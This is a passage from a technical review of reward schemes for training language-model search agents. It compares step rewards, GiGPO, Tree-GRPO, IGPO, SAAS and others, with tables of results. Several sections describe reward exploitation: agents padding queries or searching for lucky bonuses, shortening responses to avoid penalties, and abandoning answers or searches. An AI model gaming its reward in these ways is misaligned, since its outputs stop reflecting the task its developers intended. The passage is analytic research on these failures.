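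Whether step rewards change the best policy affects how to interpret an agent's searches. If they leave it unchanged, an ideal agent would search only when searching improved its answers, as it would under an outcome-only reward with a small penalty for each search. If the agent keeps the step rewards, it may search just to earn them. Whether developers later subtract those rewards is therefore more informative about why an agent searches than whether they use them.

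However, the theorem is about the best policy, and training stops long before an agent reaches it. Two rewards with the same best policy can still produce agents that search differently after 200 updates. A second goal can also be useful. IGPO's agents did well on multi-hop questions when confidence gains were their only reward, probably because those gains provided more information per rollout than a final score could.

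*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) is designed to satisfy the theorem. It rewards each turn for how much it raises the probability that a separate teacher model gives to the correct answer. The paper describes the resulting guidance as policy-invariant, which is accurate only if the teacher's score is the same constant, such as zero, at the end of every rollout. With a 7B model, average exact match was 11.8% higher in relative terms than with plain PPO.

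### Guarding against exploitation

Developers who add step-level rewards usually also add rules to keep the agent from exploiting them. Some of these rules give the agent additional goals.

IG-Search makes several adjustments to its bonus. Every token in a query receives the bonus, so the agent could collect a larger total by writing unnecessarily long queries. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the bonus by the number of tokens in the query. They also shrink very large values, so that a raw value of 6 counts as about 4.4.

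Another rule sets any value between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. The third search in the example would get no bonus, because its raw value was 0.29. This rule also limits bonuses for finding answers the agent already knows. If the agent's confidence is above about 0.61 with random passages, even perfect passages can't raise the log-confidence by 0.5, so the search gets no bonus.

Penalties caused a different problem. When Liang and colleagues subtracted the full amount for searches that did worse than random passages, the agent could stop searching altogether to avoid the penalties. They now multiply negative values by 0.1, which keeps the agent searching but also rewards luck. If a kind of query is no better than random on average, with a raw value of +1 half the time and −1 the other half, its average reward becomes +0.45. An agent can then increase its reward through searches that contribute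 nothing, which is a clearer example of a second goal than anything in IGPO.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, took the opposite approach and penalized searching. They rewarded each search by the increase in log f, where f is the probability of eventually answering correctly, as estimated by a separate 3B model. They trained this model on about 60,000 MuSiQue rollouts, labeled to show the steps where the agent reached a correct sub-question or sub-answer, and froze it while training the agent.

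This reward is based on the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. The estimate f is defined to end at 1 if the answer is right, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, as the theorem requires. If the answer is wrong, f is defined to end at 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. In practice f never quite reaches 0, so a wrong answer leaves a large negative amount. This mostly puts more weight on answering correctly, which was already the goal.

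The charge for searching does change the goal. From the third search on, Liu and colleagues subtract

$$\lambda\,\alpha^{\,t-3}$$

from the reward for search t, with λ between 0 and 0.5 and α between 1 and 1.5. At the top of these ranges, the third search costs 0.5 and the fourth costs 0.75, which together is more than the F1 score of a perfect answer. StepSearch penalizes only repeated passages, whereas this charge applies even when the search finds exactly what the agent needs.

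The charge and the step reward seem to depend on each other. With only the answer reward and the charge, the agent learned faster for about 40 training steps, but it kept shortening its responses to avoid the charge, and its performance collapsed after step 100. Adding the step reward kept response length stable. Liu and colleagues included the charge because they expected the agent to exploit the step reward without it, but they don't report a run with the step reward and no charge, so it is unclear how much the agent would have exploited it.

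With 3B models, PiCA averaged 39.6% exact match over seven question sets, compared with 33.6% for TIPS. With 7B models, the averages were 42.6% and 41.7%. Liu and colleagues give the 7B improvement as 4.4% in one place and 2.2% in another. The results in their table support 2.2%, as a relative improvement.

PiCA's penalty, which starts at the third search, should lower scores most on questions that need three or four searches. These make up almost half of MuSiQue's validation set. With 7B models, PiCA did score lower than StepSearch on MuSiQue (19.7% against 22.6%) and higher on HotpotQA (42.4% against 38.6%). But the StepSearch agent was trained on MuSiQue and the PiCA agent on HotpotQA, which could explain the pattern just as well.

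## Four reward schemes compared under the same conditions

StepSearch and Search-R1 differ in many ways besides their rewards, so their published scores don't show which reward works better. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Yibo Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) removes most of these differences by training agents with four reward schemes on the same questions, using the same software and search engine.

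Rewarding only the final answer gave the best average score in three of five settings, but its lead was small. The search format, the batch size and gaps in the document collection often mattered at least as much as the reward scheme.

### How the comparison worked

Zhao and colleagues drew 9,000 training questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B and both the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The default limit was four turns per question.

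The researchers also varied how the agent writes a search. In the Hermes format, the agent calls a search function in JSON, a structured data format. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to do this. The other format uses simple markers like those of Search-R1. The base model couldn't write JSON reliably enough to be trained in the Hermes format, which left five combinations of model and format.

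Each agent then answered 4,125 test questions four times. The questions came from the three training datasets and two others, Bamboogle and PopQA. PopQA consists of single-hop questions, many of them about obscure facts.

The four schemes are Search-R1, IGPO, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO. Search-R1 here rewards only an exact match on the final answer. IGPO adds a reward for rising confidence in the correct answer. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO also assign credit to individual steps, but they calculate it from the final score. So only IGPO rewards a search for what it contributed at the time. The comparison doesn't test a reward for finding gold documents because it leaves out StepSearch, which relies on a stronger model to write its reference queries.

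The conditions still differed in some ways. IGPO scored final answers by F1, while Search-R1 used exact match. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate for each method to keep training from collapsing.

### Two ways to credit steps using only the final score

GiGPO compares actions that different rollouts took from the same situation. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) developed it for simulated household tasks and online shopping in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. In their shopping example, an agent sees the same page of products several times. Choosing the right product leads straight to success, choosing a wrong one first delays success, and clicking through to the next page ends in failure. GiGPO discounts the final score for each further step needed to reach it, so the right product ranks first, the wrong product second and the next page last. It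 then normalises these values within the group and adds the result to the rollout's ordinary advantage.

With 7B models, Feng and colleagues raised success on the household tasks from 77.6% with GRPO to about 90%. The comparisons added only about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. However, the method differs from GRPO only when situations recur, as more than 65% did in the household tasks. A search agent's situation includes all the text so far, so exact repeats after the first query are probably much rarer. Zhao and colleagues therefore matched situations by the similarity of their text.

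Tree-GRPO deliberately creates situations that several rollouts share. In the standard setting of *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the software generates two complete rollouts, picks two random points in each, and has the agent continue from those points. This produces six rollouts with roughly the amount of generation needed for four, because each new branch requires only about half a rollout. Suppose two branches share a first search, and one ends in a right answer and the other in a wrong one. The shared search gets a positive advantage from one branch and a negative advantage from the other. These largely cancel, so most of the credit goes to the steps after the branches separate. Ji and colleagues also compare each rollout with all six, because training collapsed when they compared rollouts only within each tree, which consists of an original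 rollout and its branches.

Their method raised average exact match on multi-hop questions from 31.8% to 36.8% with a 3B Qwen model. With a 7B model, which is close in size to the models Zhao and colleagues used, it rose only from 36.4% to 37.8%.

### Accuracy in five settings

The table gives average exact match in percent, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. "Markers" refers to the Search-R1 format.

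| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.49 (1.72) | 47.23 (1.62) | 49.12 (2.99) | 44.63 (2.07) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.20 (2.09) | 44.58 (1.58) | 33.77 (2.72) | 41.81 (2.01) |
| Qwen3-8B, markers | 42.40 (2.13) | 45.44 (1.61) | 42.87 (1.92) | 44.87 (2.08) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, markers | 39.60 (2.11) | 41.21 (1.67) | 38.13 (2.01) | 41.26 (1.88) |
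| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, markers | 45.52 (1.99) | 43.54 (1.61) | 29.70 (1.00) | 40.53 (1.74) |

Search-R1 came first in three settings, by margins of 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points. It came last in another, 3.0 points behind the best method, and third in the remaining one, 1.7 points behind. Across all five settings, Search-R1 and GiGPO both averaged 44.4%, Tree-GRPO 42.6% and IGPO 38.7%. These results suggest that agents can do well without step-level credit, but they don't show that rewarding only the answer is better.

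The ranking is also fragile. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and markers, Tree-GRPO was best and Search-R1 third when training batches contained 32 questions. With batches of 64, Search-R1 rose to 44.9% and was best, while Tree-GRPO fell to 38.3% and was worst. Zhao and colleagues had each model answer every test question four times, which reduces chance variation in the test but not variation between training runs. They don't report repeating runs with the same settings.

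The search format made a larger difference than most of the reward schemes did. Under Search-R1's reward, Qwen3-8B scored 7.1 points higher with the Hermes format than with markers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 5.6 points higher. A researcher who compared a new reward in one format with an older agent in the other could easily mistake the effect of the format for the effect of the reward.

Of the four reward schemes, IGPO's results varied most across setups. It scored 49.12% and averaged 2.99 searches per question with Qwen3-8B and Hermes, but scored 29.70% and averaged 1.00 search per question with the Qwen2.5 base model.

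The agent that searched once had the best PopQA score of the four agents trained from that model, at 43.3%, because one search is often enough for a single-hop question. This fixed routine hurt it on MuSiQue's multi-hop questions, where it scored 6.9%, compared with 25.2% for Search-R1.

### Did training improve the queries?

To study the searches, Zhao and colleagues ran the four Qwen3-8B agents that used Hermes on 2,000 questions that were not in the agents' training data. At each search, they also gave the agent's history so far to the untrained model and had it write its own next query. They then compared what the two queries retrieved. Recall is the share of gold documents retrieved, and overlap is the share of retrieved documents that had already appeared in earlier searches. All figures are percentages except the number of searches.

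| Method | Exact match | Searches | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Overlap, trained | Overlap, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 63.98 | 2.00 | 37.23 | 41.73 | 4.20 | 7.87 |
| GiGPO | 63.50 | 1.67 | 49.58 | 40.00 | 10.48 | 7.64 |
| IGPO | 66.08 | 3.00 | 43.09 | 43.62 | 40.15 | 36.02 |
| Tree-GRPO | 59.50 | 2.05 | 39.76 | 42.55 | 26.51 | 8.66 |

GiGPO improved recall by almost 10 points. Recall fell slightly with IGPO and by 3 to 5 points with the other two methods, so the trained agents were not generally better at writing queries that find the gold documents. Only Search-R1 reduced overlap. Its agent looked for new material more than the untrained model did but found fewer of the gold documents.

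IGPO's overlap was 40%, and the untrained model reached 36% when it continued from the same histories. Most of the repetition therefore seems to come from searching again when there was little new to find, rather than from bad queries. With Tree-GRPO, however, the agent's queries retrieved three times as many repeated documents as the untrained model's did from the same starting points, so training itself made the queries more repetitive.

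GiGPO's higher recall may come from larger search calls rather than better-worded queries. In the Hermes format, one call can contain several queries, and the agent can choose how many documents to request, so an agent could make fewer calls and find more with each one. Zhao and colleagues count calls but don't report how many queries each one contained.

### Why the agents searched differently

Zhao and colleagues attribute these patterns to how each method assigns credit. This is an interpretation, because they did not test whether changing that part of each method changes the behaviour.

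They think GiGPO shortens searching because it discounts scores that arrive later. In an invented example, two rollouts reach the same point with a discount of 0.9 per step. One answers correctly straight away and scores 1, while the other searches again before answering correctly and scores 0.9. If the group contains only these two, normalisation turns the scores into advantages of +1 and −1. Plain GRPO would get no training signal from two correct rollouts, but GiGPO in effect penalises the additional search, and normalisation can make that penalty large.

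The data fit this explanation well. GiGPO's agents averaged between 1.58 and 1.67 searches in all five settings, and only the IGPO agent, which made a single search, made fewer. Training GiGPO without the discount would test the explanation directly.

The researchers suggest that IGPO makes the agent search more because the reward for rising confidence dominates when the final answer is wrong. Their other experiments fit this explanation less well. With the same model and format but a batch size of 64, the IGPO agent averaged 1.47 searches, fewer than Search-R1's 2.05. With batch sizes of 128 to 512, it averaged between 1.53 and 1.56. The average of 2.99 may be due more to one combination of settings than to IGPO itself.

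Zhao and colleagues think the base model that searched only once was too weak for its confidence to be a useful measure, so the reward was mostly noise. But noise doesn't obviously explain why the model settled on exactly one search. IGPO's normalisation might, because it turns below-average gains into penalties, and later searches may usually add less than the first.

Their simpler explanation for Search-R1 is that its training signal comes only from the final outcome, which leaves its way of searching free to develop. An agent may learn to look for new documents because a passage it has already read rarely helps it answer.

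With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and markers, Search-R1's agent averaged 2.98 searches with training batches of 64 and 2.02 with batches of 128, but its accuracy was 44.9% both times. This reward doesn't penalize extra searches, so chance differences in training may determine whether the agent keeps making them.

Tree-GRPO's effect on searching also differed between experiments, which is another reason not to read too much into any one of them. Ji and colleagues found that it increased the average number of searches on multi-hop questions from 2.4 to 3.0, and they present this as encouraging longer interaction. Their agents could search at most three times, so an average of 3.0 would mean they used every search on nearly every question, unless the count includes the answer. In the controlled comparison, agents trained with Tree-GRPO searched slightly less than those trained with Search-R1 in four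 of five settings.

The instructions also limit what we can infer from these counts. Zhao and colleagues told their agents to base answers strictly on retrieved information, so an agent that looked up a fact it already knew was following instructions. The original Search-R1 prompt suggested searching only when the agent lacked knowledge.

### Allowing more searches

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B agents with limits of 8, 16 and 32 turns. The table shows exact match in percent, with the average number of searches in brackets, for agents tested with the same limit they were trained with.

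| Turn limit | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.49 (1.72) | 47.23 (1.62) | 49.12 (3.00) | 44.63 (2.07) |
| 8 | 44.29 (4.00) | 43.39 (1.42) | 45.18 (2.70) | 44.74 (2.01) |
| 16 | 37.87 (2.51) | 44.96 (1.55) | 42.21 (2.96) | 42.69 (1.69) |
| 32 | 43.25 (5.40) | 42.29 (1.41) | 44.89 (2.16) | 44.29 (2.54) |

The larger limits did not improve accuracy. With a limit of 32, the Search-R1 agent searched three times as often as with a limit of 4 and scored 6 points lower. Its reward did not favour searching for its own sake, so an agent can learn to search a great deal without that incentive and without any visible benefit.

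Zhao and colleagues say in their discussion that, with a limit of 32 searches, Search-R1 and IGPO averaged about eight and the other two schemes about four. The figures shown here are lower and come from their detailed results. By these figures, only Search-R1 learned to search much more, and its increase was uneven.

The Search-R1 agent trained with a limit of 8 scored 44.3% under that limit but only 21.0% when the limit was lowered to 4 after training. The prompt doesn't mention the limit, so the agent could not plan for it. Presumably it was often still searching when the software stopped it, and so never answered.

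The IGPO agent trained with a limit of 4 turns averaged 3.00 searches under that limit, and it still averaged 3.00 with limits of 8, 16 and 32. No agent averaged more than 3.00 searches with a limit of 4, so the last turn was probably needed for the answer. The IGPO agent seems to have learned to use all the searches available in training and then kept to that number when it could have made more, rather than judging when it had enough information.

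Zhao and colleagues note that eight searches are almost always enough for these datasets, so deeper searching can't help much. They used a local copy of Wikipedia throughout because live web searches would have cost too much.

### Questions whose evidence was missing

The largest problem Zhao and colleagues found was missing documents. Many search agents train with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which lacked 295,331 of the supporting documents listed in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Of the 9,000 questions in their training set, 3,321 depended on evidence that the agent could not retrieve.

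GRPO learns nothing when every rollout in a group scores the same, so questions the agent always got wrong or always got right did not affect training. Search-R1's agent answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, including 831 that it answered correctly every time. The remaining 866 had both right and wrong rollouts, so they did affect training. In those groups, training reinforced every query in a correct rollout, although none of those queries could have found the listed evidence. The other methods had between 698 and 890 such groups.

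Zhao and colleagues think that many of these correct answers came from the model's memory. That is plausible, but the agent could also have found some of the facts in another Wikipedia article, or guessed. Some questions ask it to choose between two options, and eight random guesses at such a question would include at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time. Whatever the cause, the reward in these groups is a poor measure of how well the agent searched.

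To measure the effect, they added the missing documents, retrained the agents and tested them all on the repaired collection.

| Method | Trained on 2018 copy | Trained on repaired copy |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.69 | 49.49 |
| GiGPO | 44.11 | 47.23 |
| IGPO | 43.70 | 49.12 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.57 | 44.63 |

Repairing the collection raised exact match by 2.1 to 5.8 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the collection matters more than the choice of method. This is slightly overstated, since the best and worst methods differ by 4.9 points on the repaired copy, and only Search-R1 and IGPO gained more than that from the repair. But the flaw did hide differences between methods. When the agents were trained and tested on the 2018 copy, all four scored within 1.1 points of each other, and Search-R1 came third instead of first.

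To separate two effects of the repair, Zhao and colleagues also trained Search-R1 without the 3,321 questions whose evidence was missing. It scored about 46% with either collection, about 2 points above the original 43.7%. Keeping the questions and supplying the evidence gained another 3.5 points. So more than half of the improvement seems to come from having more questions that the agent could learn from, and the rest from removing misleading rewards.

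Jin and colleagues used the same 2018 copy and trained partly on HotpotQA, so some of their questions probably had this flaw too. The flaw probably doesn't explain why the agent given random passages stopped searching, but it could easily hide a difference of one or two points between rewards.

### A study that favours rewarding steps

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*. Their system, ReasonRAG, averaged 34.4% exact match over five question sets, compared with 32.8% for Search-R1. They presented the paper at NeurIPS 2025 mainly as a result about efficiency, since ReasonRAG used about 5,000 training questions and, by their count, Search-R1 used 90,000.

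ReasonRAG learns from steps written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. For each question, GPT-4o explores a tree of possible queries, extracts from documents, and answers. The score for a partial attempt depends on k ways of completing it:

$$Q=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{n_i}$$

Here $v_i$ measures how correct the i-th completion's answer is, $n_i$ is its number of steps, and α is at most 1. With α at 0.9, a correct answer after two steps counts for 0.81 and one after four steps for 0.66. Like GiGPO, this favours shorter attempts.

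Completing every partial attempt would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues give a language model the correct answer and have it score the steps so far. This scoring can be harsh. In one of their examples, the question was which of two films, *Il Coraggio* or *Shark Monroe*, had the director who died later. An attempt that had so far identified only the director of *Il Coraggio* scored 15, partly because it did not yet include a search for the other film. A complete attempt that began with the same query and reached the correct answer scored 88.

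The scores produced 13,289 pairs of better and worse steps. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better step relative to the worse one. A quarter of the pairs concern queries and the rest concern extracting evidence and writing answers, so the gains may come largely from better reading rather than better searching.

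The comparison of ReasonRAG with Search-R1 has several weaknesses. It used a released Search-R1 model instead of retraining one, and ReasonRAG had trained on questions from three of the five test sets. The comparison also used the 2018 Wikipedia copy with passages added from those three datasets. The Search-R1 model had trained before those passages were added, which put it at a disadvantage that the later experiments showed can be substantial. On MuSiQue, which neither system had trained on, Search-R1 had a slightly higher exact-match score.

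Their own experiments with a single workflow provide a better comparison. The untrained model averaged 22.0%. It averaged 21.3% after outcome-only training on 5,000 questions, 32.0% after outcome-only training on 10,000, and 34.5% after training on the step pairs. This is good evidence that the step pairs taught the model more per question, but weaker evidence that they lead to a better agent in the end, because the outcome-only agent was still improving quickly with more data.

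The two studies also tested different things. Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent learns more from its own attempts when the method divides credit more finely. Zhang and colleagues trained one agent on thousands of comparisons between steps written by a stronger model, GPT-4o, and had the other learn from its own attempts. Copying GPT-4o's preferred steps alone reached only 23.9%, so access to its examples was not enough. But showing that scoring individual steps made the difference would require training another agent on complete GPT-4o attempts, ranked only by their final answers.

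## Agents that stopped searching and agents that searched without need

Training on the final answer can lead an agent to search too little or too much. One team of agents stopped searching while searching was still useful. Other agents learned to search on every question, including those they could answer from memory.

### A team that stopped searching

The team that stopped searching comes from *MultiAgent-OPD* and has three roles. A Leader splits the question into subtasks, Searchers research each subtask and write a report, and an Answerer replies using the reports the Leader selects. A single model with 4 billion parameters plays all three roles under different instructions, so training one role also changes the others.

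The paper's recommended method trains the Searchers to imitate another model that has already learned to search. In the failed run, the Searchers instead learned only from whether the team's final answer exactly matched the reference. The Leader earned 0.9 for a correct answer and up to 0.1 more if the Searchers searched often.

The table follows this run on 1,000 questions. The last column divides exact match by the share of rollouts that produced an answer.

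| Training step | Exact match (%) | Rollouts without a search (%) | Rollouts with an answer (%) | Correct among those with an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.0 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 42 |
| 200 | 30.9 | 0.4 | 78.8 | 39 |
| 300 | 26.0 | 0.5 | 49.9 | 52 |
| 400 | 21.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 22 |
| 500 | 19.2 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 19 |

In the final test, the team made no searches in 20,000 rollouts. It averaged 17.8%, compared with 28.6% before training. Subtasks and reports still appeared in 99.5% of the rollouts, so the Searchers kept writing reports without looking anything up.

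### Why the searching may have disappeared

Unfinished rollouts are one plausible cause. At training step 300, half the rollouts ended without an answer and scored 0. The team could take at most 12 steps per rollout, so long searches may have run out of steps. When the team didn't search, it almost always finished, but its answers were much worse. Suppose the share of searching rollouts that finished had fallen a little further, to 42%, and 52% of their answers had still been right. Searching rollouts would then have scored about 22% overall, no better than rollouts without a search. The measurements are 100 training steps apart, so they can't show whether this happened.

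The training reward also made guessing look better than it was. During training, the Answerer wrote five answers and the team succeeded if any was right, but in the test it wrote only one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the versions that kept searching also trained with five answers.

Credit assignment was also poor because every Searcher in a rollout received the same advantage, even if the Leader had ignored its report. A good search therefore counted as a failure if the rollout never reached an answer.

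Once no rollout contained a search, the reward had no successful searches to reinforce. The Leader's bonus had no effect either, because every rollout in a group earned the same bonus of 0, and GRPO responds only to differences in reward between them.

When only the Leader and Answerer were trained directly, the team averaged 29.8%, so the damage probably came from training the Searchers on the final answer. But *MultiAgent-OPD* warns that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each training choice, and the paper doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

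The reward alone is unlikely to be the cause. Search-R1, trained from the same model, averaged 33.4% in the same test. A simpler team with one Searcher and one Answerer averaged 36.1% and made 2.86 searches per question, although its Searcher received a small bonus for searching.

In this collapse, the agent stopped searching during training even though searching still helped, whereas the agent trained with random passages stopped when searching was useless. An agent trained with an outcome-only reward can therefore learn to search and later lose that behavior as training continues.

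Agents can also become worse at searching when their reward includes more than the final answer. In *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) trained several existing systems with a limit of 32 turns and some questions that needed long searches. AutoRefine (from *Search and Refine During Think*), which earns a bonus when its notes contain the answer, came to average less than one search turn. It scored 26.0% over ten question sets, compared with 34.2% for Search-R1. The validation scores of ReSeek, which judges its progress as it searches, dropped towards zero.

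Lee and colleagues blame the notes and judgements that these two systems write at every turn, which keep lengthening the text. Their own system reviews a rollout in a separate context, and only after the rollout has produced an answer. It also excludes rollouts that exceed the model's context length from the training update, so searches aren't penalized when a rollout runs out of space. That should help if unfinished rollouts discourage searching, but the system differs from the others in too many ways for a comparison to test this.

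### Agents that stopped answering

Xu and colleagues found a related failure, which they call answer avoidance, when they rewarded a Search-R1 agent with F1 instead of exact match. The agent's score sometimes dropped sharply because it gave fewer answers, while the accuracy of the answers it did give stayed about the same.

They point out that a missing answer earns the same 0 as a wrong one, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer a wrong answer to none. But this doesn't explain why the agent stopped answering. An answer never scores below 0 and sometimes scores above it, so not answering lowers the expected reward.

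Exact match also gives 0 for both wrong and missing answers, yet training with it was stable under the same prompt. Under the original Search-R1 prompt, which requires explicit reasoning, even an agent rewarded for exact match eventually began refusing to answer, so the F1 reward is not the only possible cause.

Adding a penalty of 0.1 for giving no answer and another of 0.1 for not searching made a missing answer score worse than a wrong one, and the agents stopped avoiding answers. With the 7B model, the penalties raised the average F1 score from 47.1, the result of rewarding F1 alone, to 52.5. Rewarding exact match instead produced an F1 score of 49.6, which was also higher than rewarding F1 alone. With the 3B model, the two penalties raised average exact match from 28.8% to 32.1%.

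The remedy also encourages unnecessary searches. An agent that can answer correctly without searching now gets a reward of 0.9 if it answers directly and 1 if it searches first.

### Searching for answers the model already knows

An agent over-searches when it searches on a question it could answer correctly without searching. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with GRPO and rewarded only the F1 score of the final answer. Although there was no penalty for not searching, almost every rollout contained a search by step 50. In the final tests, all three of their outcome-trained agents searched on every question they could answer from memory.

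They found the same behaviour in other systems based on the 7B model. Search-R1 searched on 82.8% of such questions and StepSearch on 99.9%. StepSearch's rate is unsurprising because its format rule gives an answer no credit unless the agent has searched.

Tang and colleagues also counted redundant searches, which an agent makes after it has retrieved enough evidence. Their share of all searches rose to about half during training. In the final tests, it was 13% to 16% for the outcome-trained agents, so the two measurements probably use different definitions or questions.

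Not all agents trained only on their answers search this much. The 7B agent that Xu and colleagues trained with GRPO averaged 1.03 searches on single-hop questions and 1.84 on multi-hop ones. The corresponding agent in the *SAAS* experiments averaged about 2.3 and 3.4. The two studies used different prompts, starting models and answer scores, any of which could have affected how often the agents searched.

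The training algorithm can also affect how often an agent searches. Xu and colleagues trained a PPO agent that routinely searched twice, while their REINFORCE agent searched more on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones, averaging 1.68 searches on the multi-hop questions. They suggest that PPO's value model failed to detect redundant searches. But their 3B agents settled on one search per question with every algorithm, regardless of how many facts the question required.

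### How SAAS decides that a search is unneeded

SAAS finds out whether the current model needs to search by having it try without the search engine. For each training question, the software samples four rollouts with search and four without, and then sorts the question into one of three groups:

| Result | Classification | Penalty if the answer is fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least two rollouts without search are right | No search needed | 0.05 for every search |
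| None without search is right, but at least one with search is | Search needed | 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest in any correct rollout |
| Anything else | Undecided | None |

Suppose a question needs searching, and the four rollouts with search make 2, 3, 5 and 4 searches. The first three answer correctly, and the last gets no credit for its answer. The fewest searches in a correct rollout is 2, so the rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.

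The software repeats this test throughout training because the model changes. In one run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When Tang and colleagues classified the questions only once, using the untrained model, the 3B agent's average accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 45.8% when the test was repeated.

*SAAS* uses a fairly loose test for unneeded searches. If the model answers correctly from memory half the time, the test will usually class the question as needing no search, even if searching would make the model right 90% of the time. Some of the searches it counts as unneeded are therefore useful. The penalty is small enough that searching would still earn more reward on average, with 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for one search compared with 0.5 for answering directly.

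### Why a fixed penalty failed

Tang and colleagues first tried a simpler approach, applying a fixed penalty to searches on every question. Searches fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of the agent without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. They conclude that the agent had learned to avoid necessary searches too. PiCA's training also collapsed when it combined a search penalty with a reward for the answer alone.

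GRPO can make this problem much worse if the penalty applies to wrong answers. Suppose four rollouts fail on a hard question after 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches, and the penalty is 0.05 per search. The rewards are 0, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15, and GRPO normalises these into advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. As a result, even a small penalty strongly discourages searching on the questions that the model can't yet answer.

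SAAS avoids this because it applies no search penalty to wrong answers. With normalisation, the penalty has its greatest effect when the agent is already answering correctly and its rollouts differ only in how much they search. For example, if all four rollouts are right after 1, 2, 2 and 3 searches on a question that needs searching, their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

SAAS also delays the penalty. The agent first learns from the answer reward alone, and during this stage the 3B model's F1 and number of searches both rose. The second stage adds the penalty once validation performance stops improving. The average number of searches then fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, while F1 dipped slightly before remaining stable. An agent that faced the penalty from the start searched even less but reached only 40.9% accuracy, so learning to search before the penalty applies seems to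 matter.

### What the removed searches were worth

The table averages the results for the 7B model by type of question. A language model judged the accuracy of the answers.

| Questions | Answer reward only: accuracy (%) | Searches | SAAS: accuracy (%) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 56.7 | 2.3 | 56.4 | 0.8 |
| Multi-hop | 45.2 | 3.4 | 42.9 | 1.1 |

On single-hop questions, SAAS removed two thirds of the searches with almost no loss of accuracy, so most of the removed searches were probably unnecessary. On multi-hop questions, accuracy fell by 2.3 points overall and by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, so some of the removed searches had probably been useful. An average of about one search per question also seems low here, since most of these questions combine several facts.

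Across all seven question sets, SAAS lost 1.5 points with this model and less than one point with each of the other two. It still searched on 45.9% of the questions that the 7B model could answer from memory.

An agent that searches on every question it could answer from memory may do so because this reward doesn't penalize searching, rather than out of habit. Even an agent that considered each search carefully could reasonably look up an answer it was fairly sure of.

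The fall in searches during the second stage doesn't show whether the agent had been searching out of habit or judging each search carefully, because further training could either weaken a habit or teach a careful agent to search less. A better test would be to tell the trained agent that searches now carry a penalty, without training it further. A careful agent should immediately search less, while one searching out of habit would search about as much as before. The IGPO agent that kept making three searches under higher limits is better evidence of habit, because it received no further training when the limit changed.

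### Better queries without more searches

The number of searches is also a poor measure of how well an agent searches. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) improved an agent's queries while keeping their number almost the same. The method alternates between GRPO, with exact match as the only reward, and a form of self-training. After each round of GRPO, it selects a correct rollout with the fewest searches for each question. A frozen copy of the model is given the queries from that rollout, but not the passages or the answer. Training then moves the model's predictions towards those of the copy, so the model learns to search as if it had been given those queries too.

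They also varied what the copy could see. The table shows the results for a 3B model. Retrieval quality is the share of searches that return a passage containing the answer.

| What the copy sees | Searches | Retrieval quality (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra (equivalent to GRPO alone) | 2.05 | 52.0 | 42.6 |
| Queries in order | 2.12 | 54.3 | 44.0 |
| Queries in random order | 2.09 | 51.8 | 43.1 |
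| Queries and the final answer | 1.91 | 48.7 | 42.5 |
| The whole rollout | 1.38 | 46.2 | 42.0 |

With the queries in order, retrieval quality was 2.3 points higher than with GRPO alone, although the agent made almost the same number of searches. Shuffling the queries removed that gain but barely changed the number of searches. Order matters because a second query often depends on what the first one found, and most of the accuracy lost through shuffling was on multi-hop questions. Longer training doesn't explain the improvement, because an agent trained with GRPO alone for the same total number of steps never exceeded 42.7% exact match.

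These differences are small, and the measure of retrieval quality does not count intermediate facts that an agent finds. The retrieval bonus that Jin and colleagues tested does not count them either.

Showing the copy the whole rollout had the opposite effect. A copy that can already see the answer gives further queries a low probability, and the model learned to stop early even though it couldn't see the answer. It made a third fewer searches than with GRPO alone, but its retrieval quality and accuracy fell. Judged only by the number of searches, this would look like the improvement SAAS achieved on single-hop questions.

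## Research tasks that take dozens of searches

Most of the experiments so far used questions that an agent can answer with two to four searches. In the controlled comparison on such questions, rewarding the final answer worked about as well as using finer rewards. That result might not hold for long research tasks. When an agent takes forty steps and answers wrongly, a single score gives very little information about which steps were at fault. Hard questions also produce more groups in which every rollout fails, and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

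Several research groups have designed finer-grained rewards for long tasks and report gains of up to six percentage points on BrowseComp, the main benchmark. An agent rewarded only for correct answers has scored much higher than any of theirs, but it had far more extensive training before the rewards were introduced.

### The BrowseComp benchmark

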